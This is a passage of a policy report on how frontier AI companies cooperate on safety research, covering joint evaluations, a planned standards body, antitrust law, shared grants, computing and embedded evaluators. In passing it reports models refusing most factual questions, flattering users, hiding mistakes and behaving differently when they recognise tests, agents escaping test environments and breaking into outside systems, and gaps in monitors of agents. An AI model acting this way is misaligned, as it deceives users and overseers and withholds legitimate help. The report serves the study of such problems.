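OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. It also found that every model it studied except OpenAI's o3 sometimes flattered users. A developer mostly tests for faults it has already thought of, so a competitor's tests can reveal others.

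The exercise covered only models that were already on sale. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests the companies may have feared that sharing unreleased models would draw more attention from regulators. The International Center for Law & Economics repeats this suggestion but cites Felstead's article, so it adds no independent evidence.

Ordinary commercial secrecy would explain the limit as well as antitrust law does. The month the results came out, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, while still allowing safety tests. Even without antitrust law, neither company would be keen to give its next model to its main competitor. Embedded evaluators are easier to let in because they don't sell a rival model.

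### The Frontier Model Forum and its fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to advance safety research and agree on good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum gives its members a permanent place to meet and staff to organise the work, which a joint paper or a single round of tests does not.

In October 2023 it announced the AI Safety Fund, with a little over $10 million from the founding companies and several philanthropists, to pay for independent research. At $300,000 to $500,000 per researcher per year, that would pay for about 20 to 33 people for a year. If the four founding companies had split the whole amount equally, each would have paid only about $2.5 million. Coefficient's grant to Redwood Research is more than three times as large as the fund. The fund shows that competitors can share the cost of research that benefits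 them all, but it is too small to show that they would share a large cost.

The Frontier Model Forum also publishes advice based on its members' private discussions. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) draws on discussions among member companies and outside biosafety specialists, and covers how a developer should decide that a model knows enough about biology to need extra scrutiny or safeguards. Smaller companies that took no part can read the advice. But members keep their own thresholds, and the advice doesn't oblige a company to hold back a model that crosses one.

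Members also share some information privately. In April 2026, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, they were sharing information about "adversarial distillation", in which an outsider trains a model on a stronger model's outputs without permission. This is partly a safety problem, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it also threatens every member's business, which probably explains why they were willing to cooperate. Even on this problem, there were doubts about how much the law let them share.

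### From private talks to a planned standards body

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a new body in July 2026, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the American securities industry and supervises brokerage firms. The body would begin with voluntary reviews before a model's release, under federal oversight, and the reviews could later become compulsory. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared this with two rival proposals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

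Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before the subject drew wide press coverage, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down and coordinate on safety. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed support that day.

On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said publicly that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he cited the airline industry as a precedent for competitors cooperating on safety. US airlines share a great deal of safety data through a programme that the FAA helps to run, whereas the AI companies were about to try without a government partner.

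Setting up their own AI safety organization was not the first choice of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to 李's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information (*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*), the White House had drafted an order for a public-private body. The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

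On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the group's tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and its target launch date as the end of 2026 or early 2027. As of early December, the latest public reports were from late September. They describe a working group that was considering candidates for chief executive and had not decided who could join or how the body would enforce its standards.

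Its planned work, as 李 describes it, has four parts:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how companies should carry out promises they have already made voluntarily
- certifying independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the body should also test models itself. Some members thought the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had too few resources for the job, but nobody had settled how the two would divide the work.

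Very little of this is research. A standards body could require every developer to test for deception, but someone would still have to invent a test that works even when the model detects that it is being tested. The body could help research indirectly, because incident reports would give researchers better data and compulsory testing would create demand for good tests. The news of autumn 2026 is therefore stronger evidence that companies will discuss common rules than that they will pool their safety research.

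The comparison with FINRA also leaves out much of what makes FINRA effective. American brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees its rules. A company that disliked a ruling by the new authority could leave. In the account that 李 summarises, one participant in the Frontier Model Forum's work doubted that such bodies solve the underlying problem, because companies and politicians sometimes create an institution mainly to respond to public worry.

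### When competitors may do research together

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

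Joint research normally falls under the rule of reason, and the National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to use that standard for qualifying joint ventures. These include ventures that do theoretical analysis, experiments and prototype testing or exchange research results. A successful antitrust plaintiff can usually collect three times the harm suffered, but if the companies in a joint venture notified the government in time, they owe only the actual harm.

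The act doesn't protect agreements to restrict output. Three companies can therefore rely on it when they build a test together, but not when they agree to sell fewer models or release them later.

For more than 20 years, guidelines from the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made it easier for competitors to see which collaborations were legal. They included "safety zones" for arrangements that were unlikely to do harm. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, the agencies asked the public in February 2026 what new guidance should contain. They were still working on it in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts what it should cover. Experts on the panel wanted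 the safety zones back.

Other groups asked for the new guidelines to address AI safety specifically. A former FTC general counsel, writing for the Mercatus Center, listed joint research, common standards and safety testing among the kinds of cooperation that need more legal certainty. CEI, a free-market think tank, proposed a safe harbour for work on AI safety and cybersecurity that would not cover outright agreements to limit output.

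Companies can, without waiting for new guidelines, describe a specific project to the Department of Justice and ask for a "business review", a letter saying how the department sees the law in that case. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the public debate suggests. Uncertainty can still deter companies, since a lawsuit is expensive even for the side that wins. But a company that wanted to do joint research and was held back only by the law could ask for such a letter, so it would help to know how many have.

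### A test, a failure and a delay

Suppose Anthropic invents a test for whether a model has noticed that it is being evaluated, and gives it to Google and OpenAI. This is among the legally safest ways for competitors to cooperate, because each company still decides for itself what to do with a bad result, and all three keep competing on price and quality. If they develop the test together, they can register the project under the research act. The legal risk would rise if they also agreed to boycott every other supplier of tests, or to keep any model that failed off the market.

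Suppose OpenAI tells its rivals how its agents got out of a test environment, so that they can fix the same weakness. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the benefit is easy to explain. The danger is that the report might also include commercial details, such as the planned March release and price of the unreleased model the agents were running on, which rivals could plan around. OpenAI could remove such details or, better still, publish the finding, which would also help companies outside the group.

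The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created an explicit antitrust exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats. It is less clear whether a model that deceives its developers counts as a cyber threat. Felstead recommends either adding AI to the act or writing a similar law for it.

Finally, suppose the three companies agree not to release a model above a certain level of ability until they have all improved their safeguards. This could be the most useful of the three examples for safety, but it is by far the riskiest legally. A court may see it as an agreement to restrict output, one of the things the Sherman Act most clearly forbids.

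A good motive may not make an agreement between competitors legal. In the 1970s an American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, because the law assumes that competition is good and doesn't let competitors decide otherwise among themselves. AI companies would need a different argument, for instance that a short delay was a necessary part of a real joint project to repair a flaw in all their models.

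The same delay is legal if each company chooses it alone. A company can also publish a policy of not releasing models that fail certain tests and hope that others copy it, so long as the companies don't agree to this among themselves. OpenAI's charter is a borderline case. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. Felstead points out that OpenAI could decide to stop competing on its own, but would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it, which makes assisting more like an agreement. A law requiring every company to delay would avoid the problem, since no company would need a promise from its rivals.

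### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs argue the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. Most of the alleged coordination took place on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other companies publicly supported it.

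The plaintiffs also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several AI companies, that asked for government help to slow automated AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to the companies replacing competition with a private agreement. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

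Public approval of an essay is weak evidence of an agreement. Four executives can each say that slower progress would be wise without promising one another anything, and courts don't infer an agreement just because competitors say or do similar things. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if private messages showed the companies agreeing on how long to wait. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers were harmed.

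The damages could still be large enough to worry a company's lawyers. If an illegal slowdown made a subscription worth $1 a month less to each of 10 million subscribers, they would lose $120 million in a year, and triple damages would be $360 million. A lawsuit can therefore discourage cooperation even if the plaintiffs lose. However, this lawsuit concerns an alleged slowdown and doesn't challenge joint research.

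### Whether the companies need a waiver

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. In the September essay he wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the companies, or at least issued "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't believe it needed an exemption or a new law to start work, and Lehane repeated this three days later.

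OpenAI and Amodei may have had different activities in mind. OpenAI's position is convincing for joint tests, published research and most warnings about failures. Amodei's caution makes more sense for talks about the pace of development, because a conversation about slowing down can easily become an agreement to do it. A waiver that covered only conversations wouldn't necessarily protect that agreement.

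Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a limited antitrust exemption. According to Claims Journal, it would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. This would settle most doubts about reporting failures, but agreeing to delay a model goes beyond sharing information. Gold (2026) reported on September 17, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that supporters had tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. Congress seemed unlikely to pass any AI law before the end of the year.

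The Trump administration was hostile to AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. He is not against all guidance, though, since he had opposed withdrawing the old collaboration guidelines. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

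For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel in November whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities needs special protection. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that agency guidance would be useful. Several suggested business reviews, and one stressed that replies should be prompt. Another thought a standards organisation could deal with safety under existing law.

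The respondents had different reasons for opposing an exemption. One said the answer was regulation before release, because the leading developers had shown they wouldn't protect the public on their own. Another feared that technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, whereas agencies could change their guidance more easily. Only one of the quoted respondents was open to an exemption.

The survey is useful as a collection of arguments, but the Chamber is a business lobby, chose the panel itself and doesn't say how many people replied. The survey asked about a joint slowdown, which is the hardest case, so experts who see no need for an antitrust exemption there would presumably see no need for one to share a test.

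### The charge that the leaders would entrench themselves

Critics say a standards body run by the leading companies would protect them from competition. On September 13, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying he accepts the need for guardrails, and that the dispute is about who writes them and whose interests they protect. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

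Even standards that seem reasonable can keep out competitors, because large companies can spread the cost of complying over more sales. A $20 million certification, for example, would add 2% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train, but 40% to the cost of one that took $50 million. The leading companies might also choose tests that their own models already pass. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and change, could not meet a standard that requires a company to monitor every user.

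In 1980, American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, and they won by 394 votes to 390. Plastic pipes may have deserved careful study, but the recruits decided the vote. In 1988, the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law applied to what the steel-pipe makers had done.

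One reply is that the standards would apply only to the most capable models, so most small companies would never have to meet them. According to 李, the planners didn't expect to include Meta or most open-model developers in the first round of assessments. But a company could become subject to the standards as its models improved, just as it started to threaten the leaders. The companies behind the plan therefore shouldn't set the capability threshold alone.

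Hassabis argued that most of the funding would probably have to come from companies, because testing frontier models takes rare technical skill and a lot of computing power. That may be true, but companies can pay a fee without choosing the rules. Governments could collect the money in proportion to revenue and let independent experts decide what to test.

Others want the government to have the final say. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that standards must be mandatory and that a public authority should set and enforce them, partly because developers have weakened their own commitments. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* proposes letting industry help write a safety code, while government takes part in oversight and penalties. Either arrangement would make it harder for the leading companies to write rules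 for their own benefit, though large companies also lobby governments. In autumn 2026, the federal government showed little interest in taking on such a role.

Even if the critics are right about the companies' motives, they may be wrong to reject every standard the companies propose. A rule that requires prompt reports of escaped agents could help both the public and the companies that wrote it. Critics would learn more by asking whether the rule burdens the leading companies too, whether smaller developers had a vote, and whether a company that fails an assessment can appeal to someone who doesn't work for its rivals.

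The antitrust objection is much weaker against joint research if the companies publish it. A free test for deception is most useful to a small developer that couldn't afford to build one, and it doesn't stop anyone from selling a model. But if the companies kept the test to themselves, they could advertise their models as safer while denying competitors the means to catch up.

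## Shared grants, computing power, model access and public institutes

AI safety researchers can share resources without changing employers or waiting for rival companies to agree on rules. One fund can pay for projects at dozens of universities, and one cluster of chips can serve laboratories in several countries. Companies can let outsiders examine their unreleased models, and governments can hire their own testers. All of these arrangements already exist in some form, and they are much less likely to cause antitrust trouble than an agreement between companies to delay models.

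### Grants from a common fund

The Alignment Project is a fund for alignment research that companies, governments and private donors all pay into. The UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put it at over £15 million when it opened in July 2025. By February 2026 it had passed £27 million, about £5.6 million of it from OpenAI, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now lists 16 supporters:

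- Public bodies: the UK institute itself, two British research funders (UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes.
- Companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.
- Donors, investors and others: Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Halcyon Futures, Sympatico Ventures, the Safe AI Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

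Google and Meta are not on the list.

Grants in the first round ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Grantees could also get cloud computing and regular conversations with one of the institute's own alignment researchers. At the launch, DIGIT reported a budget of up to £5 million for the computing. Griffin (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. About 60 succeeded, or one in 13, and received an average of roughly £450,000 each. The fund is worth about $36 million, enough to pay 70 to 120 researchers for a year at $300,000 to $500,000 each.

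The fund is a working example of competitors sharing costs. OpenAI paid about a fifth of the total, so each pound it gave helped fund almost five pounds of research. Four companies contributed even though Google, which paid nothing, can also read the results. The sums are small for them, however, so the fund is little guide to whether they would share a bill of hundreds of millions.

A shared fund can also stop suddenly. In February Capacity expected a second round later in 2026, and in March Griffin expected it that summer. The UK AI Security Institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it plans other academic grants. About 740 applications failed in the first round. If even one in ten deserved funding, the fund turned down more deserving projects than it supported.

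The UK AI Security Institute has also run a smaller scheme on societal resilience. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, runs its own programme for academics. The first round, announced in 2025, divided $10 million among 27 projects, an average of about $370,000. The Center for AI Safety also offered the grantees computing power. One foundation can decide faster than 16 partners, but its programme depends on one family's interests.

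Some companies give away their own services instead of money. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning AI models (training an existing model further on new data). The credits are for research on open models. One suggested project is to train a model in defensive cybersecurity and measure how much better it also gets at attacking. Another is to build safeguards that still work after someone retrains the model to remove them.

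At the price in TasteVal, $50,000 would rent an H100 chip for about 20,000 hours, enough for 500 of that study's 40-hour runs. That is a lot for a doctoral student, but the credits can't pay the student's salary, and they work only on Thinking Machines' platform. The company also benefits, because it had just released two open models, and research on making such models safer helps it sell its services. That matters less because other developers of open models can use the published results too.

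### Shared computing power

A shared cluster lets a researcher use many chips for a short time instead of a few chips all the time. Suppose an experiment needs 256 chips for one day. A group with four chips would need 64 days to run it. If 64 such groups pooled their chips, each could use the whole cluster for one day in every 64. Each would get the same total computing power, but a group whose idea was wrong would find out one day after starting the experiment instead of 64 days after.

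A group with four chips cannot run some experiments, however long it waits. An open model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 800 gigabytes at the usual precision. A typical research chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least ten chips to run. Researchers can compress the model, but then they are studying a slightly different one.

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety opened a cluster of 256 A100 chips, the generation before the H100, for safety researchers. Researchers apply with a project and use the cluster free. Renting 256 H100s for a year at TasteVal's price would cost about $5.6 million, and A100s cost less. The center chooses who gets access, so a researcher whose idea of safety differs from the center's might have to find computing power elsewhere.

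Governments run much larger clusters that serve all the sciences. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, a £225 million machine with 5,448 chips that opened fully in July 2025. Researchers apply for time through public calls. If safety projects got 5% of that time, they would have the equivalent of about 270 chips, slightly more than the Center for AI Safety's cluster has. The United States began piloting a National AI Research Resource in January 2024, using computing time from federal agencies and companies.

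Even the whole of Isambard-AI has only about a twentieth of the chips used to train a frontier model. Lack of access to models is a greater limitation. An academic with 1,000 chips can study the internals of an open model but can't do the same with the latest Claude or GPT, because the companies don't release the weights (the trained parameters).

### Levels of model access

Outsiders can study a company's models at several depths:

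1. Ordinary use. Anyone can pay to send a model questions. They see the finished answers, usually without the model's full written reasoning, and the company can refuse requests or close the account.
2. Testing before release. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5 these tests covered deception, cyberattacks and laboratory planning in biology, among other subjects.
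3. Access to internal models for a limited exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, along with non-public information. The companies approved what METR disclosed.
4. Embedded evaluation. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to that of its staff, and can study how it trains, uses and monitors its models.

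Open models don't fit on this scale. A researcher can do almost anything with the finished model, more than most embedded evaluators can, but may know nothing about the training data or the developer's precautions.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during development, so a test just before release could not have prevented it. Some risks also come from the company's procedures. For example, a monitor may work perfectly but cover only half of the places where staff use agents, and testing the model would not show this. A model may also behave well in the final test because it recognises the test, whereas records from earlier in training might show when it began to recognise tests.

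These are good reasons for access during development, though not all of them require a permanent place on site. METR reported that one of its staff found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks in Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents. Later in 2026, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks. At $300,000 to $500,000 a year, each person's three weeks cost less than $30,000.

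### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR employees had begun working in its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories the two agreed on beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

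Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older, less generous agreement that let Anthropic veto or redact the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing from that review, but under the newer approach the company removed a great deal from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

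That assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

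Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it did this because rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that there were redactions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

The two reviews probably differ more because of what METR saw than because of Anthropic's attitude. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from a written risk report, while the later team saw data on training, computing and staffing. Deeper access gives the evaluator better evidence but may leave readers with less, because they have to trust METR's judgment about facts that only METR and Anthropic know.

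Anthropic compares this arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Unlike METR, examiners have the legal power to demand documents and to stay even if the bank wants them to leave. Their reports are mostly secret, but METR can publish its conclusions. Anthropic has also said that it and other companies pledged to work with independent evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though companies can abandon that pledge more easily than banks can abandon their legal obligations.

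METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work. The staff time, about two and a half people for 11 weeks, cost roughly $160,000 to $260,000. METR could easily afford this after raising about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation, including tests of safeguards and attempts to make models misbehave (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better.

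Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, well under 1% of Accenture's revenue of about $70 billion. Accenture could survive losing the contract, but the unit that does the evaluations depends on it far more, and its managers will want to keep the client. If several companies paid a fixed fee into a fund and someone else chose the evaluator, the managers would have less reason to please any of them. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support such work, including its funding.

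### What OpenAI gave its four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Each organisation has its own subject and terms.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to work against their developers, whether models have tried this inside the company, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities within the access it has agreed with OpenAI.

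Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave, has published the most detailed access terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, that gives Transluce's staff access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. The staff can read the models' raw reasoning and review some of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

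OpenAI has several ways to limit what the assessors publish:

- It can ask for redactions of confidential information. In Apollo's case it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- It can request a delay before publication.
- Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models at all.
- Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

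Apollo and Transluce can explain publicly how these limits affected their conclusions. Transluce will also give its complete report to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its developers, the committee would know, but the public might learn only that Transluce had left something out.

In September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees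 "help you find your blind spots", and an evaluator can't ask for a document without knowing it exists.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this work, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees. Transluce expects broader access for a second assessment in early 2027. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought OpenAI had chosen good assessors and important questions but had not kept Altman's promise. Both judgments seem right, since six weeks with a few models is a reasonable start for a pilot but lets assessors see far less than an employee can.

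### Why evaluating is different from doing research

Evaluators and researchers need different permissions because their aims differ. Evaluators usually ask whether a particular company's model or safeguards are safe enough, while researchers more often want to learn why something happens and how to change it, in a way that holds for other models.

Suppose an assessor finds that a model hides its mistakes from its users. To find the cause, a researcher might train ten versions of the model, each with a different change to the data or the scoring, and see which ones stop hiding mistakes. The assessor can examine snapshots from the original training, but those cover only one training run. Training ten new versions would use a great deal of the company's computing power and could delay its own work.

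Evaluators also have to publish less than a researcher needs. A conclusion such as "the company's monitoring missed some of this behaviour" is useful to the public even without the evidence, but another researcher can't build on it without the method, the data and enough detail to repeat the experiment. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face pointing out that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, which no company is likely to hand over.

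Access to a company's models can lead to research when the company takes part. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested training methods intended to prevent scheming, and showed how a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Such projects give outside researchers a say in the experiment, but they depend on OpenAI's interest in the question.

Of the four agreements, Goodfire's is the closest to research. Its staff will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training and help find faults, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work. Goodfire may well learn more of use to other scientists than a formal assessor would, but it is less clearly an independent check.

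Companies could offer research access separately. A university group might submit an experiment, company engineers would run it on an internal model, and the group could publish the results after a short security review. The group's researchers would not have to move to San Francisco or see the model's weights. The company would still choose which experiments to run, unless an outside panel made the choice and the company promised a fixed amount of computing power in advance.

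### Public institutes

Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and other countries now have AI safety institutes. The institutes test models, develop better tests and advise their governments. Most depend on companies' voluntary cooperation and can't stop them from releasing a model.

The British institute is the largest. It spends about £66 million a year and says it has recruited more than 100 technical staff, twice as many as McAleese counted, although some recruits may have left. Its staff have priority access to leading models and can use public computing power. The institute tests models, does its own research on alignment and on controlling AI systems, and funds other people's work. Its chief scientist is Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind. When the Alignment Project opened, the UK government quoted him calling alignment "urgent and under-resourced".

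Congress allowed the American body up to $10 million in 2024, roughly a ninth of the British institute's annual budget. In June 2025 the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and narrowed its mandate to focus on voluntary standards, dangers to national security such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assessments of foreign models. It is also the industry's main federal contact for testing. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported another new director in 2026. Frequent changes of director make it harder to plan research that takes several years.

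The British institute has more researchers, but most of the leading companies are American and answer mainly to Washington. The American center is closer to those companies and to security agencies with secret information about weapons, but it has too few people to make full use of these connections.

The institutes' international network, whose members were nine countries and the European Union, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Members announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. They have also carried out several joint exercises, in which institutes in different countries ran similar tests on the same models in several languages and compared their results. A later exercise tested agents in the same way. The comparisons showed how much a result can depend on translation, technical settings and who marks the answers.

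This work is useful for making test results in Tokyo and London comparable. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety" and describes the work quite well. The network has no laboratory or large budget of its own, so each member still has to persuade its government to pay.

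### How the options compare

| Option | Cost | Speed | Independence from companies | Obstacle it removes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common grant fund | £27 million for about 60 projects | About seven months from launch to awards | High, though companies supply some of the money | Lack of money for researchers outside companies |
| Company credits | Up to $50,000 a project | Probably weeks | Moderate, since the work depends on one company's service | Small computing bills |
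| Shared cluster | About $5 million a year for 256 chips, £225 million to build a national machine | Quick to use, slow to build | High | Experiments too large for one group's chips |
| Embedded evaluation | Perhaps $200,000 for an 11-week assessment | Weeks or months | Limited, since the company sets the scope and can redact | Outsiders' ignorance of unreleased models and internal practices |
| Public institute | From about $10 million to $90 million a year | Years to build, then weeks per test | High on money, lower on access | Governments' reliance on companies' own accounts |

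The independence column is the most debatable. A computing cluster is independent of the companies because it holds none of their secrets. An evaluator embedded in a company could be honest and well funded and still know only what the company chose to show.

Combining some of these options would do more than using them separately. The Alignment Project gives its grantees money, computing power and expert advice, but grantees have no general right to study unreleased models. The British institute that runs the project has early access to such models. If the companies agreed, it could host a few grantees for several months to run their experiments there.

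None of these options adds many experienced researchers in the short run. Apollo's work at OpenAI will occupy six people for four months, or two person-years of expert labour, and METR now has staff working with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Grant panels, computing cluster managers and public institutes also look for people with similar knowledge.

They also can't make a company run an experiment it doesn't want, or train a frontier model solely to study how it becomes dangerous. The Alignment Project's entire budget would pay for only a fraction of one such training run. Nobody is responsible for the list as a whole, so 60 grantees, four assessors and ten governments could each have sensible reasons for leaving the same problem alone, and nobody would be working on it.

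## Proposals for one large joint safety research institute

A single large institute could take on safety problems that scattered grantees, assessors and government testers do not address. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that 12 European countries founded near Geneva in 1954. Chatham House notes that there is no single global institution for research on safer AI.

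Proposals for a joint institute cover two very different plans, a laboratory that studies how to make AI safe and one that builds frontier models. In a 2023 course project on the comparison with CERN, Darryl Wright warned that some proposals don't make clear whether their aim is to promote safety or capabilities.

### The AI Safety Project

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues described an AI Safety Project, an institute that would do only safety research. It would have a lot of computing power, its own engineers, and access to companies' models under agreements with the leading developers. Few groups outside these companies have even two of these three resources. The institute would recruit leading experts in AI, safety and related fields to make advanced systems reliable and harder to misuse.

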